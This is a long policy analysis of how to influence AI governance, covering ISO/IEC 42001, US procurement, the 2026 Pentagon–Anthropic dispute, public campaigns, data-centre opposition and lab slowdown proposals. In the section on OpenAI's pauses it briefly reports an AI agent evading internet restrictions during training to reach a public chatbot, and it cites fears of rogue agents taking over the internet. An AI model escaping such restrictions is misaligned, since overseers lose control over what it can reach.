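ISO and the IEC, which write international standards, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, for example by assigning responsibility for risks and keeping records. Independent auditors can certify that a company follows it. Anthropic got a certificate in January 2025, and several large cloud companies got theirs around the same time. The standard has led companies to document their processes and pay for audits, but a company can pass without its models meeting any particular level of safety. The Europeans decided it didn't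 meet the AI Act's requirements for quality management, so their standards committee, JTC 21, wrote a different standard.

The OECD's most influential text on AI may be its one-sentence definition of an AI system. The OECD revised it in November 2023, and the EU put a nearly identical definition in the AI Act. California's SB 53 also uses much of the same wording. A definition matters because it determines which systems a law covers, but it doesn't require anyone to do anything. The OECD's broader AI principles, from 2019, spread to more countries. Within weeks, the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them. They were probably easy to agree on because they require so little.

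The OECD's director of AI policy therefore has wide but shallow influence. A few meetings could be enough to change a definition and affect laws on several continents. Getting the OECD to recommend a strict limit on frontier models would be far harder, because it works by agreement among its member governments, including the United States.

### Who writes a purchase contract

As customers, governments can also set requirements for AI companies without passing a law. In the United States, most standard contract terms come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the Defense Department, NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA) issue jointly. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies what else to include. A contracting officer then negotiates the details and signs the contract. The table shows the main instructions for buying AI that agencies had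 received by early 2026.

| Instruction | Issued by | What contracts must do |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum M-25-22, April 2025 | OMB | Stop suppliers from training public models on non-public government data without consent; make it easier to change supplier |
| Memorandum M-26-04, December 2025 | OMB | Require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral |
| AI strategy memorandum, January 2026 | Secretary of defense | Allow "any lawful use" |

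None of these requires a supplier to show that its model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OMB could add this requirement with another memorandum, and a few officials would write most of it. That is why procurement appeals to people who want safety rules but doubt that Congress will pass them.

A condition can reach beyond the original contract. The main contractor may have to impose it on subcontractors. A supplier may find it cheaper to change its product for everyone than to maintain two versions. Other buyers may copy the clause to save the work of writing their own. In March 2026, for instance, GSA proposed requiring civilian agencies' AI suppliers to allow any lawful government use too.

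There is some good evidence from construction that government purchasing rules can change what private buyers do. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) compared Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard with similar cities that did not. In the cities with the requirement, private developers also adopted the standard more often, and more local professionals trained in it. The effect reached neighbouring cities too. It may not carry over to AI, because an architect who learns to design green buildings can sell that skill to anyone, while an AI company can confine a government's condition to a special version of its model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, which it built for national security customers.

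### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The hardest test of a buyer's influence began with a dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic over two sentences in a contract. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025, it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed in detail.

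Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude Gov or technically enforce either prohibition, so both depended entirely on the contract.

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written for. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department mainly argued that elected leaders and their appointees, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Emil Michael,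 who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception, which would be a strange arrangement during a battle.

On 9 January 2026, the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept that term. If it didn't, the department would label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

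At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began to remove Claude within days. Hegseth's department formally applied the label on 3 March.

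Even then, the negotiators had not given up. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael's memorandum justifying the label, written two days earlier, had counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The two sides had nearly agreed on wording in private, but the public fight made a compromise much harder, which fits the warning that technical negotiators lose control once an issue becomes noisy.

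### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because the department had relied on two different laws. Anthropic lost one and won most of the other.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The label under a procurement law for national security systems, plus Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans | The label under a 2018 supply chain security law |
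| Ruling | 27 August: the measures were illegal | 25 September: the label was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it | The department had good grounds to see a security risk |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The department tests each model before deploying it, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down afterward. Lin also noted that the government kept trying to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic for its views.

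The appeals court in Washington viewed the risk differently. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because Anthropic supported AI regulation. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side, had argued that a supplier's conditions can create an operational risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. That is a fair point about relying on one supplier, but it seems a better reason to buy from someone else than to ban other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

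The administration was divided. In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signalled that relations with Anthropic were improving, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026), but Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the Defense Department was keeping its ban. Later that month, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

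On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree, because it had reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the government. For now, the Pentagon and contractors working on its systems can't use Claude, though Lin ruled against the wider bans.

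### Which way the buyer pushed

The department got AI companies to offer terms with fewer limits. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions before the dispute became public. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the ban. It added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans only after criticism. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns as Anthropic. A buyer with several willing suppliers can usually get the terms it wants, even if one supplier refuses.

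The contract itself gave the department little power over Anthropic, because it was worth at most $100 million a year, well under 1% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue. The threat to Anthropic's business with other customers was much more serious. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It still didn't give way, and its stock market listing went ahead in November. An ordinary buyer, such as a city or a health service, couldn't make nearly as large a threat, so it would have even less chance of changing a company's mind on something the company considered essential.

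Purchase conditions could still work for safety measures that companies don't mind much. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from October that would make the secretary of defense set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance. A company that already writes such reports for California or the EU would lose little by sending another to the Pentagon. But the Pentagon would also decide how to act on the reports, and in 2026 it wanted its suppliers to impose fewer limits.

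## Two views against targeting powerful actors

Some people reject the whole strategy of finding powerful actors and trying to change what they do, whether the target is a president, a chip supplier or a standards committee. Some campaign groups argue that leaders follow public pressure, so effort should go into changing what ordinary people think and do. Other critics argue that competition leaves leaders very little choice, because a company that holds back will lose its place to one that doesn't.

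### The case for going to the public

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international agreement to stop training the most powerful AI models until developers can show that such models are safe. It organises protests and helps volunteers write to politicians because it believes politicians won't take on a rich industry until voters make them. ControlAI, a nonprofit based in London, publicises the risk of human extinction from AI and makes it easy for people to contact their representatives. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, is more concerned about the power AI companies already have. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* urged campaigners to start with the ways these companies harm ordinary people's interests, and to support workers who organise against the companies.

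These groups have some good reasons to avoid competing for access, since AI companies can always pay for more lobbyists. Public opinion may also last longer than a relationship with one official, because a president can replace a chief of staff, as Trump replaced Susie Wiles.

The public already seems to want regulation. In 2025, Gallup found that 80% of US adults wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. But agreeing with a pollster is easy, and legislators mainly want to know whether the issue will change how anyone votes.

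Protests can show that people care, but experts disagree about how well they work. In 2023, Apollo Academic Surveys and Social Change Lab asked 120 academics who study protest about disruptive tactics, such as blocking roads. About 69% thought these were effective for a cause that most people know about and support, but only 30% thought so for a well-known cause with little support. Concern about AI is probably closer to the first case. However, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found in a series of experiments that extreme protests reduced support for a movement, even among people who already agreed with it.

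The best evidence that protests can change what politicians do comes from the Tea Party, a conservative American movement. Madestam and colleagues (2013) compared places with and without rain on the day of its first national protests in 2009. Rain kept people at home but had nothing to do with their politics. Where it stayed dry, more people protested, Republicans won more votes the following year, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. But the Tea Party brought out hundreds of thousands of people that day, while PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025 drew a few dozen.

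### Local opposition to data centres

Campaigns against data centres are a better test, because many more people have joined them and the results are easier to see. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. That roughly matched all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over those three months, according to Fortune (2026). Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums on new data centres, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one.

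Data Center Watch's figures combine delayed projects with blocked ones, though a project that starts six months late is very different from one that never starts. Some news coverage dropped the distinction. Data Center Watch also sells a detailed version of its findings, so it benefits from interest in the subject. The growth was smaller by value, since Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an earlier count of $98 billion in a single quarter of 2025. Opposition also doesn't explain every delay. The same article reports an estimate that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 might be late, partly because of power shortages and permit problems.

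City councils and county boards made many of the decisions. In December 2025, the council of Chandler, Arizona, voted 7–0 against a data centre that Kyrsten Sinema, a former US senator, had lobbied for. Three months earlier, Google withdrew a plan for one in Indianapolis shortly before the city council was due to vote on it. A former senator has much better access to officials than most residents do, but the residents could fill the council chamber and vote in the next election. A council member may win by only a few hundred votes, so a few hundred angry neighbours matter far more to her than they would to a president.

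Most of these opponents were objecting to higher electricity bills, heavy water use and noise, not trying to make AI safer. One resident quoted in Fortune complained that a utility's customers, not the developer, pay for infrastructure improvements. A developer can meet that complaint by paying for its own power plant, but that doesn't change what the models can do. AI Now would still regard this as progress, because it wants people to have more power over the industry. For someone worried about losing control of advanced AI, the campaigns help only if they slow the whole industry or bring people into politics who later care about other risks too.

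It isn't clear that local opposition to data centres slows the industry much. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer changed the cooling system and continued the project outside the city limits, and Arizona's utility regulator approved its power supply that December. The industry will probably still get the computing power, though without using the city's water.

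### What it costs to change people's minds

AI may itself change how hard it is to win over the public. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's ratings by 8.3 points. The AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing.

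The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

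The difference in cost is even larger. The debaters earned £30 an hour plus a bonus of about £8.50 per conversation, so a typical 14-minute conversation cost about £15.50, not counting preparation. An AI system could write its side of the same conversation for a few pence.

But these people had been paid to talk. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that could try to persuade people only when the subject came up naturally. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For some participants, whenever universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) came up, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of it. Others used an ordinary version for eight weeks and then had one conversation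 in which a chatbot openly argued with them.

On a question about a basic income of $1,500 a month for everyone, the single open conversation moved opinion by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved it by about 1 point, too small to distinguish from no effect. The main problem was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to get people talking, but 40% still never heard the argument.

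The two studies together suggest that a good argument now costs very little to produce and that most of the cost of mass persuasion is in getting people to listen. If a campaign paid people $5 each for an open conversation about AI policy, and the conversation had the same effect as the one about basic income, changing one person's answer would cost about $24 ($5 ÷ 0.21). Changing a million people's answers would cost about $24 million, less than a quarter of what Leading the Future planned to spend on the 2026 elections.

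The real cost would probably be much higher. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. In a separate test about social media, the effect fell by about 40% in three weeks. The other side can also use AI to argue back, and people who change their survey answers may still never write to a legislator or change their vote. Even so, open conversation seems much better value than hidden persuasion, which would also lose campaign groups their supporters' trust if anyone discovered it.

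### Why one company's restraint may not matter

Mechanize, a startup that helps AI companies train models to do people's jobs, makes a more fundamental objection. In its essay *The future of AI is already written* (2025), it argues that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. Mechanize points out that different people have often invented the same thing at about the same time. If someone had persuaded Alexander Graham Bell to give up on the telephone, Elisha Gray would still have had one ready. Mechanize also notes that isolated civilisations developed many of the same technologies.

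Mechanize hopes to profit from automation, so it would benefit if people thought resistance was pointless. Its argument can still be right, and a simple example shows why it is hard to dismiss. Two AI companies must each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 1, B earns 8 |
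| **A races** | A earns 8, B earns 1 | A earns 3, B earns 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which A earns more by racing whatever B does. It earns 8 instead of 6 if B slows down, and 3 instead of 1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both companies race and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had slowed down.

Now suppose an outside group persuades A's chief executive to slow down alone. A loses $2 billion, B gains $5 billion, and B may soon have the model that A chose not to build. S in the basic ratio is then close to zero, however powerful A's chief executive looked beforehand. If B is the less careful company, S is negative. A's directors may also look for a chief executive who will race.

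A government can change this by fining any company that races. Racing always earns a company $2 billion more than slowing down, so a fine of slightly more than $2 billion is enough to make both slow down. Neither company then pays the fine, and each earns $6 billion instead of $3 billion, so both should want the government to threaten to fine them.

The companies might also manage without a fine if they expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Each could slow down for as long as the other does, and race from then on if the other breaks the agreement. If d is the chance that there will be another round, keeping the agreement is worth at least as much as breaking it when

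**6 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 8 + 3d ÷ (1 − d), or d ≥ 0.4**

This works only if each company can check what the other is doing. It also fails if they think the next model will settle the race, because d is then close to zero. That is also when a slowdown would matter most.

Mechanize's historical examples are better evidence that somebody will build a technology than of when or how carefully they will do it. A year's delay made little difference to the history of the telephone, but it could matter a great deal if researchers need that year to learn how to control a new kind of AI. Countries have also given up useful technologies together. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they phased out CFCs, the chemicals in fridges and aerosols that were destroying the ozone layer. But manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs, and nobody has an equally profitable substitute for advanced AI.

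### OpenAI stops twice

Events in 2026 tested the replacement argument. In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and slowed the model's development, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its concern came from two developments, the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. It also announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

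In the next, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. An AI agent had got around the company's internet restrictions during a training run in September and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

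No law required either pause, and competitors could keep training, so OpenAI had some choice despite the competition. But both pauses were short, and by November it had released Astra and an updated version. It also had selfish reasons to stop, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and regulatory action that might have cost it more than pausing to fix the problem. The pauses show that a leading company can stop for a couple of weeks to deal with a danger in its own systems, but not that it could slow down for a year to reduce a danger that its competitors were also creating.

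### Nine hours in September

By then, the heads of the leading companies were asking to slow down together. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of badly behaved agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months such a group could take over much of the internet.

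The essay proposed three steps. Each frontier AI company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step straight away but said the other two needed coordination.

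*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei within nine hours. But Amodei's essay may not have changed many minds. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report from the day before, in which Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies. Musk's support is more surprising because, although he signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, he had since stayed out of the industry's own calls for a slowdown.

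David Sacks replied that OpenAI and Anthropic should slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that help the companies instead of the public. The challenge was reasonable, since Altman himself said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

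But competition rules are an obstacle to a joint slowdown. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. The European Union stopped granting such individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Nine days after the essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit accusing the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, at the possible expense of their paying subscribers. Even if the suit fails, it gives the companies' lawyers a reason to discourage further talks.

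OpenAI did keep one promise on 16 November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations were starting work inside the company. A company gives up much less by agreeing to inspections than by delaying a model, but inspections could make a joint slowdown easier, because a company is more likely to keep its side of an agreement if it trusts someone to check the others.

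### Fourteen days or sixty

The best evidence of how much freedom Amodei thinks he has came on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements, including risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI systems that improve AI. He proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a version of this rule without waiting for the law, but its waiting period was 14 days, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

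The comparison is rough because the two rules may not cover exactly the same models, but Amodei was apparently willing to accept a wait four to six times as long if every competitor had to accept it too. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Anthropic can evidently hold back for weeks on its own, but for anything much longer, Amodei wants a rule that binds everyone.

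OpenAI took a similar position the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman asked for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Before passing each agreed threshold, companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said that its own pause had hurt it competitively and that a company holding back alone could lose ground. OpenAI didn't specify the first threshold or what evidence a company would need to pass it. Landymore mocked Altman for worrying that AI was moving too fast, implying that Altman could do something about it himself.

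The joke is fair, but the companies are behaving as the two-company example predicts. Each slows down a little where doing so protects its own business, and asks for a rule before doing anything more expensive. A company that never intended to slow down could make the same request, because it risks little by asking for a law that may not pass. It would help to know whether its leaders also stop funding opposition to such laws. Brockman, for example, was one of Leading the Future's original backers.

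Competition can also push companies towards safety. Amodei says that when new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, and it probably works best for practices that take little money or effort. But if he is right, a company that acts first can sometimes change its competitors' behavior rather than just lose to them.

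### Where targeting still makes sense

Neither objection rules out targeting powerful actors. Public pressure often works by making particular officials easier to persuade. Suppose it costs $30,000 to brief a senator, and the briefing normally raises the chance that she supports a bill by two percentage points. If worried voters are already calling her office, the same briefing might raise it by ten points. The cost per percentage point then falls from $15,000 to $3,000, although a group that paid for the campaign behind those calls has to count that money too. Berkowitz reported that in September 2026, less than two months before the midterm elections, legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to do something about AI. Having a draft bill ready was much more useful then than it would have been in a month when no voters were calling.

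Somebody still has to turn public worry into a specific request. Officials who hear only that people dislike AI may respond with a speech or cheaper electricity for residents. The campaigners' and insiders' approaches therefore work better together, and ControlAI already combines them by briefing legislators and encouraging the public to write to them. Doing both risks letting public attention wreck a quiet negotiation, as it nearly did between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

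The replacement argument is a good reason to target actors who can bind all competitors, such as a national legislature, rather than a single company. OpenAI accepts much of this reasoning in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which says that pacing requires collective action by the companies together with "government interventions that shift incentives". Persuading a chief executive can still be worthwhile even if the company can't slow down much alone, because a company that supports a law won't spend money to defeat it.

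Governments that can bind everyone also tend to be slow. In June, Amodei compared them to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). Their power also stops at their borders. Tucson's council could control what happened inside the city, but the developer could avoid its control by building outside it. A US law would cover every American company but no Chinese one, and Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead. If that lead is six months, a US law could allow up to six months of extra safety work, and anything beyond that would need China's agreement.

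## Is the most influential actor the best one to target?

Even if only a national government can bind every AI company, lobbying it may not be the best choice for everyone who wants to change AI. Influence raises only S in the basic ratio, and the most influential people usually have the most lobbyists after them. A group with $200,000 could spend it on consultants who know the White House, or it could keep two experts on a standards committee for three years. To choose between these, the group needs at least a rough estimate of every term in the ratio.

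### Two models for comparing targets

The Effective Institutions Project published one of the few serious attempts at such estimates in 2021. Its framework contains two models. One evaluates a specific plan, such as getting an agency to adopt a new emergency procedure. In simplified form:

**value per dollar = (opportunity − risk) ÷ cost**

To estimate opportunity, the user judges how much good the change would do and how long it would last, then multiplies that benefit by how much their own involvement raises the chance of success. If the plan has a 30% chance of success without them and a 40% chance with them, they multiply by the 10-point difference. They can also add likely side benefits, such as lessons for a similar campaign elsewhere.

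Risk covers the ways the effort could make things worse. A clumsy campaign might exhaust the patience of an agency's officials, so that a better proposal fails two years later, or it might damage reformers' reputations at other institutions. A successful effort could also do harm by making an institution better at pursuing its own aims at everyone else's expense. For example, an AI company that learned to make faster, better-informed decisions might use that skill to get further ahead of its competitors.

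The other model compares institutions before anyone has a plan for changing them:

**potential benefit = what is at stake × possible improvement × (1 − share others would achieve)**

The stakes are the difference between an institution's best and worst plausible performance, both in ordinary years and in extreme ones such as a war. The user scores the institution's expected performance from 0 to 100, then scores it again assuming reformers make a massive, well-designed effort. The possible improvement is the difference between the two scores.

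This model has no cost term, and the effect of a massive effort may be a poor guide to what the next $1 million would do. The Effective Institutions Project treats the result as an upper bound. Its example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) illustrates how loose that bound can be. Using its highest guesses, the project attributed 0.171 percentage points of existential risk over the next century to the FDA's decisions, mostly through pandemics. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other disaster from which humanity never recovers. The project guessed that reform could remove 60% of the FDA's share, and that other people would achieve half of this anyway:

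**0.171 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.05 percentage points**

The project thought the true figure was more likely between 0.0001 and 0.001 points, 50 to 500 times smaller than the upper bound. Anyone who ranks institutions by their upper bounds is assuming that each bound is too high by about the same factor.

### A ballot initiative in Zürich

The Effective Institutions Project illustrated its model for specific plans with a campaign that had already succeeded. In 2016, the Effective Altruism Foundation, then based in Switzerland, launched a ballot initiative to make the city of Zürich give more foreign aid and choose projects by their cost-effectiveness. In November 2019, almost 70% of voters approved a milder version, which raised the aid budget from about $3 million to about $8 million a year and directed the city to consider research on what works.

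The project measured the benefits in WELLBYs, or wellbeing-adjusted life years. One WELLBY is a gain of one point on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction, for one person for one year. It used these estimates:

- The new policy would produce 700 to 25,000 WELLBYs a year and last 25 to 80 years.
- The campaign had a 9% chance of success. Nobody else was planning anything similar, so the foundation could take credit for all nine points.
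- Two other Swiss campaigns inspired by this one added between 4 and 1,500 WELLBYs.
- A badly run campaign might have put off reformers in other cities, at a cost of up to 80 WELLBYs.
- The foundation expected the campaign to cost $100,000, and it actually cost about $220,000.

The table compares the result with two well-studied ways of helping poor people.

| Use of $100,000 | Range (WELLBYs) | Median (WELLBYs) |
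|---|---|---|
| Zürich campaign | 40–10,000 | 1,600 |
| Cash transfers | 180–900 | 400 |
| Anti-malaria work | 1,500–8,500 | 4,000 |

The median estimate is that the campaign did four times as much good as giving people cash and 40% as much as preventing malaria. But the range of estimates is so wide that the campaign could have done less good than giving cash or more than preventing malaria.

The result also looks low given the inputs. A 9% chance of one year's benefits is worth 63 to 2,250 WELLBYs, and the benefits should last at least 25 years. Yet the project estimated the campaign's total value, before costs and risks, at only 40 to 20,000 WELLBYs. It didn't explain the gap, which may come from how its simulation treated future years.

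The 9% estimate is a bigger problem because it referred to a different proposal. It came from a 2016 fundraising appeal that the foundation published under its German name, Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus. About 11% of popular initiatives pass, and the foundation thought its chance was slightly lower because it was asking for 1% of the city's budget, or about $90 million a year. The Effective Institutions Project therefore combined the chance of winning this huge increase in aid with the benefit of a small increase.

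The city council and influential charities thought the foundation wanted far too much, and the initiative's chance of success fell below 1%. The foundation later blamed itself for not taking the time to settle internal disagreements about what to ask for. But Swiss cities commonly answer an initiative with a counterproposal, and Zürich drafted one. Jonas Vollmer, who represented the foundation, persuaded the council's finance commission to add a mention of effectiveness to the draft, and in return he promised to withdraw the original initiative. Vollmer then put the chance of winning the vote at 77%, partly because 75% of earlier counterproposals in the city had passed.

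By then, the original proposal had at most a 1% chance of yielding an extra $84 million a year, so it was worth at most $840,000. The compromise had a 77% chance of yielding about $5 million, so it was worth about $3.9 million. By asking for much less, the foundation made its campaign more than four times as valuable. The original proposal probably still helped, since the council wouldn't have written a counterproposal without it. California's SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 in the same way.

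The campaign cost about $215,000, made up of about $25,000 in spending by the foundation and $190,000 worth of senior staff time. Counting only the foundation's spending would understate the cost by a factor of almost nine.

Zürich's city council is not among the world's most influential institutions. The foundation chose the city for its large budget and left-leaning majority, so it needed only 3,000 signatures to reach an institution that was already sympathetic. This illustrates how a less powerful target can yield more for the same resources, but it is only one example, and the project selected it after the campaign had won. Voters later rejected two other initiatives that the foundation had launched through a related group, one for basic rights for primates and one for a ban on factory farming.

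### The 2022 ranking

The Effective Institutions Project used its model for comparing institutions to produce its 2022 ranking. It collected 1,207 candidates and cut them to 77 using an expert survey, the membership lists of 55 global commissions and its own judgment. It then profiled 41 of them. For each, it estimated how a hypothetical, well-designed effort costing $100 million would affect people's wellbeing over ten years and existential risk over 100 years.

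Thirteen institutions reached at least one of the two top tens.

| | Technology companies | Governments and international bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Both top tens | Amazon, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI | Executive Office of the US President, US National Security Council, Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party |
| Wellbeing over 10 years only | Google | State Council of China, World Health Organization |
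| Existential risk over 100 years only | Alphabet | European Union, US Congress |

AI companies ranked highly on existential risk largely because the project used risk estimates that were much higher for AI than for other dangers. The project acknowledged that this would distort its ranking if those estimates came disproportionately from people who were unusually pessimistic about AI.

Parts of the ranking also went out of date quickly. Neither Anthropic nor Nvidia appears in either top ten. The project suggested OpenAI, which then had about 250 employees, might be more open to correction than older institutions because it was small and had altruistic roots. But when the board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, almost all the staff threatened to leave.

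The top ten institutions in the ranking accounted for over 70% of the total opportunity to reduce existential risk. The project put that total at up to 1.2 percentage points, so an average top-ten institution offered about 0.084 points, roughly seven times the 0.012 offered by an average institution among the other 31. But the project assumed the same $100 million for every institution, so it couldn't show whether some were cheaper to improve. If reformers could have achieved the same 0.012 points at one of the other 31 for less than about $14 million, it would have been better value than the average top-ten institution.

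### Guessing who will listen

Readers who commented on the ranking doubted that it properly accounted for how hard each institution is to change. They argued that the most powerful institutions may be the least flexible, and that the project's estimates of their openness were guesses made from outside. One commenter noted that people already spend billions trying to influence some of these institutions.

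The project's own descriptions partly support the critics. It called the route to influencing China's Politburo "extremely narrow", and it wrote that Meta's leaders had mostly tolerated outside pressure as a normal part of doing business. Both institutions still made both top tens. People with no special knowledge of the institution wrote 24 of the 41 profiles, relying on desk research. The whole exercise took 250 to 300 hours, which allows at most about seven hours per profile on average.

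Ian David Moss, who directed the work, replied that the model already allowed for the difficulty of changing powerful institutions. The researchers assumed that large, bureaucratic or socially distant institutions were harder to influence unless they had evidence to the contrary. Moss agreed that the estimates were fuzzy, because judging an institution's openness usually takes inside knowledge. The ranking was meant to help decide where acquiring that knowledge would be worth the time. He also suspected that the critics exaggerated the difficulty, noting that LinkedIn showed he had seven connections in common with the White House chief of staff, which he hadn't been trying to cultivate.

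Seven shared contacts might have got Moss a meeting, but they are weak evidence that the meeting would have changed anything. The contacts also soon became less useful, because that chief of staff, Ron Klain, left the job in February 2023.

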